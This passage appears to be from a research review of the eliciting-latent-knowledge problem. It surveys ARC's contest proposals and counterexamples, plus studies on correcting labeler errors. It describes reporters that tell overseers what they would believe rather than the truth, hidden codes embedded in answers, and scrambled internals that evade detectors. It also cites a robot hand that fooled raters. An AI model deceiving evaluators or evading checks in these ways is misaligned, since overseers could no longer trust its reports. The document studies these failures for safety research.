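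| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Translator | Complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Translator | Translator | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Complex process | Simple process | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Complex process | Complex process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
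| Complex process | Translator | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Simple process | Any | – | – | Doesn't fit the labels |

The simplest pair of heads that fits has a translator as its first head, which is the one the designers would use. Its closest competitor predicts the complex process with one head and the simple process with the other. If agreement between those two saved 900 bits, the pair with the translator would be only 100 bits simpler.

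Christiano called the assumptions behind this result somewhat heroic. The result requires that predicting the complex process take more bits than predicting the simple one. He thought this most likely if the complex process relies on AI systems as large as the learner, because a model can't easily simulate another model of its own size. But predicting the simple process efficiently might require equally complicated tricks.

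The small set must also be varied enough to determine correct language use, or agreement won't save all 10,000 bits. Agreement between the two labeling processes on that set must be unsurprising, so that it saves less than 1,000. The large set must contain no mistakes that the learner can predict, since those would favor a head that predicts the complex process. The calculation also considers only nine pairs of heads, and a real learner might find others.

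One reader doubted that the small set could teach enough about language. Open questions have many true answers, and choosing among them depends on what the person asking cares about. Examples with only one correct answer might teach a learner to turn facts into sentences without teaching it which facts to mention. Christiano proposed eliciting answers to closed questions first, then using them to build more open-ended help.

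He presented the whole scheme as work in progress, and thought it relatively unlikely that any specific part of it would hold up.

### What else the condition can save

Hubinger, who worked on these ideas with Christiano, looked for ways the scheme could also help the labeler model. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, he points out that a model can specify which condition its second stage has to satisfy, and agreement between the heads is just one option. The model needs extra bits only to state the condition, and it saves bits whenever few world models satisfy that condition.

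A labeler model could, for example, require its world model to be logically consistent. A translator can impose this condition as well as agreement, but the two savings may overlap. Suppose consistency alone saves 3,000 bits, agreement alone saves 10,000, and both together save only 11,000, because a consistent world model already gets some of language right. Then the net costs are:

labeler model: *N* + 1,000 − 3,000 = *N* − 2,000

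translator: *N* + 11,000 − 11,000 = *N*

The labeler model has a 2,000-bit advantage, which is exactly the size of the overlap. Hubinger suggested imposing the conditions in successive rounds so that the translator's rules could also benefit from consistency, but he hadn't fully worked this out.

The labeler model could impose a more damaging condition, which is that its world model must predict one part of every training input from another, such as the end of each video from the beginning. Almost no world model can do this, and those that can must already contain most of what there is to know about people and their language. Agreement between the heads then offsets almost none of the complexity of the translator's rules. Hubinger thought this problem was probably fatal to the original scheme.

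His patch is to require agreement on every possible input, so that the condition no longer depends on the training data. But people can't answer every possible question correctly. The model therefore needs a test for whether a person should be able to understand the question, and this test leads to new problems:

- **Cost of the test.** Checking whether the person's answer matches the translator's would make the condition trivial, so the test needs some other definition, which takes extra bits.
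- **People who avoid hard cases.** The learner could alter its human model so that some complicated situation never arises. Hubinger's example is a person who never chooses to live for a million years. The learner then doesn't need to get that person's answers right.
- **People with rocks for brains.** If the simulated person understands nothing, the test exempts every question and the heads never have to agree.

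The learner wouldn't end up with a model of a person with a rock for a brain, because that model wouldn't produce the training answers. But the model still reduces the saving, which depends on how rare agreement is among all possible human models. If a very simple human model satisfies the condition automatically, agreement is no longer rare.

Hubinger considered the rocks basically fatal to the patched version. He thought the best solution was to define, without referring to the human model, a set of basic factual questions that any person should answer correctly. For people who avoid hard cases, he described a change that doubles the penalty for altering the human model, though this might not be enough.

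He also questioned the assumption that a model can divide its bits between the two stages without penalty. A Gaussian prior penalizes a change less when it is spread over many parameters than when it is concentrated in a few. A learner might therefore split its computation between the stages in a way that invalidates the calculation. An architecture that can grow, with a penalty proportional to its size, might avoid this.

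### Penalizing computation time

In their December 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues considered adding penalties to the reporter's training. Penalizing long descriptions fails if a large predictor makes the translator longer than the labeler model. They therefore turned to penalizing running time, which may favor the translator because it can reuse the predictor's inference.

The counterexample assumes that the training cases are easy to reason about. Suppose human-style reasoning about a video takes a billion steps, however large the predictor is. If the translator has to read every variable in the predictor, it is faster than human-style reasoning when there are 100 million variables, but 10,000 times slower when there are 10^13.

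The penalty works better if some training cases require very difficult reasoning, because the labeler model's running time then has no fixed limit. But the predictor must already have solved those cases. If the answer depends on breaking a strong code, for example, the translator may not know it either. Christiano and colleagues thought a clever dataset might give the translator a large enough advantage, and considered this more promising than any strategy they had discussed earlier.

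### Penalizing late variables

A predictor that simulates events in order represents the theft of the diamond before it computes the final frames of the video. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. If the robber leaves behind a screen that later rips, the labeler model has to wait for the rest of the video to determine whether a person will notice.

Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. They would also penalize it for its own computation, since otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

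This fails when a person's belief can be predicted before the outcome can. Suppose a competent robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the person will certainly believe that the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that the person will think so can stop at this point, while the translator still has to work out whether the diamond will be stolen.

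The Alignment Research Center received several variations on this idea in its contest. Some entrants wanted to limit how many of the predictor's variables the reporter can read. Others wanted to penalize the reporter if a second network could reconstruct the footage from those variables. Both approaches have the same problem, because determining what a person will believe may take fewer variables than determining what is true.

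Another idea was to give the reporter a small fixed set of variables for each question. But a predictor might store what it knows as a list of statements, adding them in whatever order it infers them, so nobody could say in advance where the fact about the diamond will be.

### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If someone rearranged those variables, the translator's answers would become gibberish. A labeler model reads only the actions and the predicted footage, so it would work with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

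Christiano and colleagues therefore considered a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. Halving that number reduces the penalty by one bit. The translator receives a similar saving in the two-headed scheme because few human models would agree with it.

A labeler model can get the same credit by memorizing what the real predictor looks like. It answers as usual if the predictor matches the memorized one and gives nonsense otherwise, so it works with exactly one predictor. Memorizing takes extra parameters, which would favor the translator if the predictor had a long description. But an enormous predictor could have a short description. For example, a physics simulation may track a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. The labeler model then needs to memorize only the laws, while the translator still has to identify people and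 diamonds among the atoms.

### Checking answers against each other

People may be able to detect a labeler model by comparing its answers. Suppose the vault carries out nearly the same actions in two cases, but tampering is obvious on camera in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, people have reason to suspect that it is a labeler model.

To pass such checks, a reporter must give consistent answers across inputs without any information about which answers people will compare. Christiano and colleagues hoped this could make translating the easiest way to do well.

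However, they expected that there is always some dishonest way to give consistent answers, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. The effort of finding it might also depend on how complicated the human's model is, not on the size of the predictor. Translating would then again be slower for large enough predictors. They considered this argument far from conclusive, and thought that some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

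A discussion of the proposal focused on a reporter between the labeler model and the translator. This reporter uses a world model twice the size of a person's, while the predictor's is a trillion times the size of a person's. One participant expected such a small improvement to remove only a small share of the inconsistencies. Another replied that the biggest differences between human and AI beliefs are probably the easiest to correct, so the intermediate reporter might look almost as consistent as the translator while being much simpler. People are also wrong about how some things are related, and a translator whose answers contradict those beliefs could look less consistent than a reporter whose answers match them.

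The Alignment Research Center awarded a prize for a related idea, penalizing sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera during each of a series of thefts, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth theft, this takes about two milliseconds, so the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. A labeler model reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, while the translator reports a theft every time.

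To apply the penalty, the designers need to know which situations are similar, and the obvious measure is whether the predictor's internal states are similar. But if a predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting "not" changes its state only slightly while greatly changing the situation it describes, so the translator's answers would change sharply too.

Experiments with existing models have also given mixed results. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for tasks that people can't supervise, including training without labels and training only on easy cases. They built datasets around three realistic difficulties, and no method did reliably well on all of them. Combining methods sometimes helped.

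### Using the world model as a random seed

When the footage is the same, a labeler model gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or stolen. Several contest entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

A reporter can satisfy this by giving random answers. Suppose a person who watched the footage would think there was a 95% chance that the diamond is safe and a 5% chance that someone hacked the camera. The reporter could convert the predictor's internal state into a number between 1 and 100 and report a hack if the number is 5 or lower. Its answers would then depend on the state but have nothing to do with whether there was a hack, because the reporter uses the state only as a source of randomness.

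A stronger proposal was to reward reporters for *useful* information. A second AI would receive the reporter's answers and use them for a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be hard for it to use. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check.

Designers can remove the reporter's choice of words by allowing only short answers, and they can make answers harder to invent by requiring consistency. Even then, the reporter could put its code into details that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. When tampering is possible, the footage leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering occurred. The center awarded prizes to proposals that only such a code could defeat, because it wasn't sure the code would be practical.

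### Removing the model of the human

Since the labeler model has to reason as a person would, designers could try to detect that reasoning and penalize it. One contest entry called the aim mind-blindness. Its author proposed training a separate network to predict people's beliefs, and a detector to predict that network's internal state from the reporter's. The reporter would be trained to answer questions correctly while keeping its internal state uninformative to the detector. The author argued that a reporter might disguise its weights, but that hiding a simulation of a person while running it would be harder.

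The Alignment Research Center responded to the contest entries with a counterexample, a scrambled model of the labeler. Any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but whose internal workings are useless for any other task. Cryptographers consider even a very strong form of such scrambling plausible, and a much weaker form would be enough to defeat the entries.

The disguise makes the labeler model longer and slower, so it helps only if the labeler model had a large enough lead over the translator. By Christiano's figures, that lead is 9,000 bits, so the labeler model would stay ahead with a 2,000-bit disguise but not with a 12,000-bit one. Many of the center's other counterexamples also assume that the labeler model is much simpler and faster than the translator. They show that a penalty can fail in the worst case, which was the center's standard, but the same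 penalty could still lead training to choose the translator when the two are close in simplicity and speed.

Another group of entrants tried to keep the gap small at every step by training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. The smallest predictor might have a short translator. Training would penalize each later reporter only for its differences from the one before, so updating the translator slightly could incur a smaller penalty than switching to a labeler model.

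The center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, it might first track individual cells and later start tracking whole moving objects too. The new representation can start with almost no influence on the predictions and grow smoothly, but the translator needs a complete new set of rules as soon as that representation appears. If those rules take more bits than a labeler model, training would add a labeler model for the new representation. The resulting reporter would translate some of the predictor's knowledge and answer as people would about the rest.

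### The center's later work

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress toward a solution or have a clear sense of why the problem is hard. After about nine months of work, around the time of the contest results, one researcher put the chance of a complete solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps one in three.

The center has since changed its approach. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the change and calls the original problem sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on current models.

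The new work began with a narrower goal. *Competing with sampling* says that the Alignment Research Center reoriented itself in 2025 around outperforming random sampling as a way to understand what neural networks output. Sampling means running a network on many random inputs and tallying its outputs. The center wants to estimate the same quantities by analyzing the network's structure. Its guiding belief, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that such estimates can be as good as those from sampling.

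The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, describes how this principle led to a series of concrete technical problems over roughly the previous 15 months. ARC also started a public contest to improve its estimates for simple networks with random weights. These networks haven't learned anything, so they are still very different from a predictor that contains information about a theft.

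Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to explain mechanistically why trained networks behave as they do, use those explanations to predict their behavior in new situations, and then design better training objectives. The explanations could distinguish the two reporters even if they give the same answers in training. The explanation for the translator's correct answers would involve the diamond's position, while the explanation for the labeler model's would involve the footage. An objective that took this difference into account could favor the translator.

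Christiano thinks it very likely that every regularity in a network's behavior has an explanation, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance of achieving the center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The center hasn't recently spent much time on how to turn explanations into training objectives, because he expects finding the explanations to be the main obstacle.

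## Can better labels, or a model of the labeler's errors, favor the concept?

Designers could change the labels instead of the penalties or the prior, by collecting labels that a model of the labeler can't reproduce. The translator would then fit the labels better, so it would no longer need to be simpler. To collect such labels, designers need cases that would fool a person watching the footage, and another way to get the correct answers.

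### Labelers who know more than the watcher

Christiano and colleagues first looked for correct labels from the operator who plans the tampering. He can only use tricks that a person could think of, so a reporter can match his labels without translating if it reasons with human concepts more thoroughly than the watcher does.

To get past that limit, Christiano and colleagues considered giving the operator AI assistants that would propose hypotheses, run experiments and teach people the results. The operator could then carry out and label plans that depend on newly discovered facts. The assistants might be untrustworthy, and several proposals try to prevent this by breaking each task into smaller parts until a person can check the smallest ones directly. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that this works.

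The remaining difficulty is the computation needed to help people understand what the predictor has learned. The predictor learns through gradient descent, but people need explanations they can follow, and these may take more computation to produce. Christiano and colleagues imagine a successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation. They want a method that adds only a little to the computation used to train the predictor, so the assistants may reach that limit before people understand everything the predictor represents. A reporter can then fit every label by reasoning as well as possible with the best concepts people could learn within the limit, and still miss a theft that depends on anything beyond those concepts.

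Imitative generalization replaces the teaching with a search. The designers consider many possible changes to people's beliefs about the world and train a model to predict what people would forecast if they adopted each one. They keep the change that gives the best forecasts. Suppose people normally give a certain flicker in the footage a probability of 1 in 1,000, but would give it 1 in 4 if they believed that heat can corrupt the camera's memory. The belief saves about 8 bits on that piece of footage, so the search favors it even if no scientist has proposed it. People who adopt it can then label plans that exploit the effect.

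The search fails if the picture that forecasts best contains nothing recognizable as a diamond or a robber. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who simulate it. People could run the code to forecast everything the camera will show, but they would still have to find which parts of the computation correspond to the diamond. Finding the right match might take a few years, whereas discovering the code would have taken tens of thousands, and the match might be obvious once someone found it. But they had no general procedure for recognizing the right match, so Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data wasn't enough and turned to regularizers.

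These are worst-case failures. With all three strategies, more cases still get correct labels, and a labeler model has to imitate someone better informed. This helps if the better-informed person takes many more bits to model than the translator does. Christiano's scheme with two output heads relied on a similar difference between a simple and a complex labeling process.

### Mistakes that do no harm

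Christiano hoped for labels "that aren't wrong in any way that the model can identify", though they could still contain mistakes. In his example, a person counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden from view. If the model doesn't represent the hidden chair either, the mistake gives a model of the labeler no advantage, just like the guard's mistake about a perfect replica of the diamond.

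He proposed getting closer to this by having people compare answers instead of writing them. The model produces two answers to a question, and people add the pair to the training data only if they are confident that one is better. When people write the answers, every mistake they make that the model could have avoided counts against the translator. With comparisons, a mistake counts against the translator only if the model produces the good answer and people confidently rank that answer below a worse one.

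Suppose people misjudge 5% of questions, and skipping the 40% they are least sure of removes nine tenths of the mistakes. Of 1,000 questions, 600 remain, including 5 mistakes, so the error rate is 0.83%. In the earlier example, the labeler model took 50,000 more bits than the translator and needed about 175,000 labels to overtake it if the mistakes were completely predictable. At the lower error rate, it would need about 719,000.

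The mistakes that remain are also the ones people make confidently, as they usually do when a hacked camera shows an undisturbed diamond. Christiano therefore wanted people to question the model about why they might be wrong. They would withhold judgment if its explanation was plausible enough, even if they couldn't verify it. Training would neither penalize nor reward a model for making up such explanations, so Christiano hoped that the changes to the prior would favor the translator. He also advised against collecting data while skilled adversaries are trying to mislead the labelers. He had no clean proposal for putting this into practice.

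### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Asking several people the same question also removes mistakes. Suppose three guards are each wrong in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong at once:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases. If all three guards are wrong about the same cases, however, the vote is wrong as often as a single guard. The table also includes a mixed scenario, in which glare causes every guard to err in 5% of cases and their other mistakes are independent.

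| How the mistakes are related | One guard | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Half of each guard's mistakes are shared | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All mistakes are shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the mixed case, shared mistakes make up half of each guard's errors but 87% of the errors left after three guards vote. Voting removes mostly random slips, as it did with the workers' labels for small images, so the remaining errors may be easier to predict.

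Agreement between labelers has the same weakness when it is used to decide which labels to trust. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model that checks each step of an AI system's reasoning about biology. Several automatic labelers judged every step. The researchers measured how far the labelers agreed on that step and on its 20 nearest neighbors, then used both measures to choose training examples and decide which labels to ignore. The paper reports competitive results with fewer labeled steps. But labelers that make the same mistake agree perfectly, and if they also make it on similar steps, the wrong label scores as reliable on both measures.

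### Imitators that beat the people they imitate

A learner trained on many people's answers in effect takes a majority vote whenever it gives its most probable answer. The networks trained on mislabeled digits did this.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this in chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained networks to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The networks saw only the moves and the results. A setting called temperature controlled how they chose moves. At temperature 1, a network picks each move as often as it predicts people would play it, while near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Near 0, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. The researchers called this transcendence.

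They also proved that lowering the temperature is necessary in a simplified setting. If *k* players are equally represented in the data, an ideal network learns the average of their move probabilities:

*f*(move | position) = (1/*k*) × Σ *f*ᵢ(move | position)

A network that chooses moves at these rates gets the players' average result, which can't be better than the best player's. But suppose every player finds the best move in a difficult position 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A network at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time, while one near temperature 0 almost always finds it. In the experiments, most of the improvement from lowering the temperature came from a small share of positions.

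A third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, didn't play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues connect this to less diverse data, since a vote among players helps only if they make different mistakes.

These networks are labeler models because they learned only to predict what people do. They outplayed everyone they had learned from because the researchers had them play the most common move. A system can therefore be more accurate than every one of its labelers without being a translator, and such a system will still be wrong wherever the labelers' most common answer is wrong.

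Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, separated this effect from two others. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They trained the language model GPT-2 on text the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts, the model's most probable answer was correct for over 80% of the questions. About 20 experts gave the correct answer to each question, while the others gave many different wrong answers.

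The researchers note that people often share misconceptions. A model can still learn the right answer if people write mainly about what they know. Suppose 90 people have the same false belief about cameras and 10 specialists know better. If each specialist answers 20 camera questions and everyone else answers one, correct answers outnumber wrong ones 200 to 90. Letting labelers skip questions outside their expertise could have a similar effect.

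Abreu and colleagues also describe how simplicity can help. One expert may know which town a person was born in, while another knows which country the town is in. Neither can name the person's country of birth, but a model that learns to combine the two facts can. If a general rule for combining facts is simpler than memorizing every combination, a learner biased toward simple rules may find answers that none of its labelers knows. In their experiments, however, they had the experts write only true facts, so the model had no mistakes to copy.

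### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the human labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained language model label a set of examples and looks for labels that fit together. It gives a complete set of labels the score

score = *α* × Σ log *P*(label *i* | example *i*, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

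The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model can predict each label from the others. The number *α* sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. Without the second term, giving every example the same label could score very well.

Suppose a model has to label four claims as true or false. The first two are that honesty is more harmless than lying and the reverse. The other two are that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests and the reverse. Opposite claims can't both be true. Among the labelings that meet this constraint, the one that favors both honesty and correct code scores well, because the model can use its concept of harmlessness to predict each of those labels from the other.

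Checking every possible labeling would take too long, so ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. In one test with all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

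Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on these labels and compared them with the same models trained on other labels.

| Task | Labels used for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | Correct labels | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | Correct labels | 92.0% | 90.9% |
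| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | One person's judgment per example | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct labels | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The third row shows an improvement over human labels, but the researchers set the right answers for that task by a majority vote of four people. ICM may have come closer to the majority just by avoiding individual labelers' mistakes. The last row is better evidence that a model can be more accurate than its labelers, because the right answers came from what the bloggers had reported about themselves. People who tried the task were right only about 60% of the time.

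The researchers also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and compared it with one trained on the company's human labels. A separate reward model rated the two about equally overall. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

ICM works only for concepts that are salient to the model, meaning ones it readily uses to sort the examples. To show this, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the task indicated that preference. Wen and colleagues also expect that people will still have to check whether a model interprets a concept as intended.

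Salience is closely related to description length. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods like ICM favor answers with a short description under the pretrained model. For example, if the model gives a set of 100 labels a joint probability of 2^−20, specifying those labels takes only 20 bits given the model. Removing human labels removes the labelers' mistakes from the training data, but the result still depends on whether the truth or "what people would say" has the shorter description under the model.

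Canavan and colleagues built some datasets in which another feature is more salient than truth. One contained true and false political statements whose political leaning was unrelated to their truth. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. Accuracy also fell on math problems when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. In place of ICM, the researchers used a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy.

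### Correcting individual raters

Designers could estimate the labelers' errors and subtract them instead of avoiding them. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to make this correction for reward models that learn from people's choices between two responses.

The usual training method pools everyone's choices and ignores who made them, so the reward model fits an average rater who may not resemble any real one. *PEBS* (2026) estimates a correction for each rater and moves it toward the group average when there is little data on that person, a technique called shrinkage. As an illustration, suppose a rater appears to be 4 points harsher than the others, and the designers multiply that difference by *n* / (*n* + 30), where *n* is the number of ratings from that person. They would correct by 1 point after 10 ratings and by 3.6 points after 270.

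A correction like this removes differences between raters but can't detect an error they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) discusses errors that depend on raters' state while they work. These errors push choices in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompts, and raters who work under the same conditions may all make them. The paper predicts that reward models will learn such errors and that more data won't reliably prevent this. Its example is a bias that raises the probability of choosing a response from 50% to 53%. By the earlier formula, predicting this bias saves about 0.0026 bits per choice, but that offsets 1,000 extra bits of description after about 385,000 choices.

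*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a teacher with a known bias. Each response's true quality is a weighted sum of its 20 features, with weights *w*. The biased teacher instead uses *w* + *μv*, where *v* is a random direction and *μ* sets the size of the bias. If the bias is as large as *w*, the teacher's weights typically point about 45 degrees away from the true ones, which reverses roughly a quarter of all comparisons. More labels from this teacher would only help a learner estimate the wrong weights more precisely. To find the bias, the designers would need some labels from a more accurate source.

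### Why simplicity can't separate aims from errors

If every labeler shares an error and no correct labels are available, designers have only people's behavior to learn from. They might hope that the simplest explanation of that behavior will separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that it doesn't. They describe a person with two components. The reward function *R* gives the value she places on each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns those values into behavior, and includes all her biases and limits. Her behavior *π* is then

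*π* = *p*(*R*)

An observer sees only the behavior *π*, which is compatible with any reward function because some planner always maps one to the other. Suppose a guard lets in a thief disguised as a cleaner. The table gives five explanations that predict exactly the same behavior from the guard in every situation.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Why she let the thief in |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the diamond safe | Sensibly, with some mistakes | He fooled her |
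| Nothing at all | By a fixed rule for each situation | The rule required it |
| To do exactly what she does | Always takes the action she values most | She wanted to |
| To avoid exactly what she does | Always takes the action she values least | She didn't want to |
| To have the diamond stolen | As in the first row, but working against her own aims | She got what she wanted by mistake |

A simplicity prior doesn't rule out the strange explanations. Any pair of a planner and a reward function produces the behavior if one applies the planner to the reward function, which takes only a few extra bits to specify. Given the behavior, a few more bits are enough to construct the second, third or fourth explanation. Each of these is therefore at most a small constant *c* longer than the shortest possible explanation:

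*L*(strange explanation) ≤ *L*(shortest explanation) + *c*

The fifth explanation reverses both parts of the first, so their lengths are also nearly equal. The result holds only in a programming language where these basic operations are short. A contrived language could use a single symbol for the correct explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann gave reasons to expect the sensible explanation of a person's behavior to be longer than the strange ones, though they didn't prove it. The sensible explanation has to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so behavior alone doesn't determine where a person's aims end and their errors begin.

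The second explanation in the table closely resembles a labeler model, since it predicts what the guard does without describing her aims. But the theorem is about aims, and a learner has more evidence about a factual question such as where the diamond is. Footage is evidence of the diamond's location, which the learner can represent without watching the guard. The theorem also considers only explanations that reproduce all of her behavior, including her mistakes. A translator trained on correct labels doesn't need to explain those mistakes, so it may be much shorter than a model of her behavior.

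Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a learner needs normative assumptions, which it can't get from observation. These are assumptions about what people value or what counts as reasonable behavior. People routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Even a weak one can help. For example, designers might assume that the guard acts in line with her aims when the facts are in plain view. If she then stops every thief she recognizes, they can reject the explanation that she wants the diamond stolen.

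### What did the labeler think she saw?

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the stronger assumption that the designers know what the evaluator believed when she gave her rating. It describes an earlier experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes just moved in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on video, and people rated it highly. A designer who knew that they believed the hand had grasped the ball could count the rating as approval of grasping instead of what the hand did.

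In their model, people judge outcomes by features, each with a weight *R* that represents how much the evaluator likes or dislikes it. The true value of an outcome depends on the features it has, while her rating depends on the features she believes it has:

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature × *R*)

rating = Σ (believed strength of feature × *R*)

Lang and Forré illustrate this with samples of computer code that have four features: a security vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The strengths in the table below come from their example. The ratings assume illustrative weights of −5, −2, 1 and 3, which the learner doesn't know.

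| Sample | Vulnerability she sees | Syntax errors she sees | Simplicity she sees | Validity she sees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 (actually 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Suppose the evaluator rates only the first four samples. A learner that models her as seeing everything will infer the right weights for the other features but a weight of zero for vulnerabilities, because sample D contains one and still gets a 3. If the learner instead models her as having missed the vulnerability, it avoids this conclusion but can't determine the weight. She never saw a vulnerability, so any weight fits her ratings, including one that rewards vulnerabilities.

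Sample E settles the question because its rating is −2. Sample D shows that validity is worth 3, so a vulnerability is worth −5. The learner can then work out that the true value of sample D is −2, although the evaluator rated it 3. She doesn't have to correct that mistake, because recognizing the vulnerability in sample E is enough.

In general, the remaining ambiguity consists of the changes in true value that can result from changing the weights without changing any rating. Lang and Forré write it as

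ambiguity = Λ(ker *E* ∩ *V*)

Here ker *E* is the set of weight changes that leave every rating the same, *V* is the set of weights the designers consider possible, and Λ converts weights into true values. The ambiguity disappears if the actual features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features the labeler believed she saw in the rated examples. Prior knowledge can also remove the ambiguity by shrinking *V*. In another example, a child needs to rate only three stories instead of four if the designers know that her weights for scary scenes and moral lessons are exact opposites.

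In the vault example, one theft in plain view could be enough for the learner to infer that the guard dislikes thefts. But to give a hidden theft its true value, the learner must identify it as a theft. The model assumes that the actual strength of each human feature is known for every outcome, and finding those strengths is the translator's task. This form of the method therefore works out what the labeler values once a translator is available, but doesn't provide one.

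Lang and Forré suggest relaxing this assumption by letting the designers use a different set of features, as long as it can represent everything the evaluator's own features can. They propose taking these features from the internal activations of a large pretrained model. The learner would fit weights to the features the evaluator believed she saw, then apply the same weights to the features actually present. This works if human concepts are weighted sums of the model's features, as research on interpreting language models suggests some are. But a larger set of features can leave more ambiguity. With 4,096 independent features and no other restrictions, the learner would need at least 4,096 rated examples to remove it.

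The designers would also need to predict what the evaluator believed about each example, which is much of what a labeler model does. They would use the prediction to interpret her ratings, not as the reporter's answer. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical, so it does not establish how accurate the model of her beliefs would have to be.
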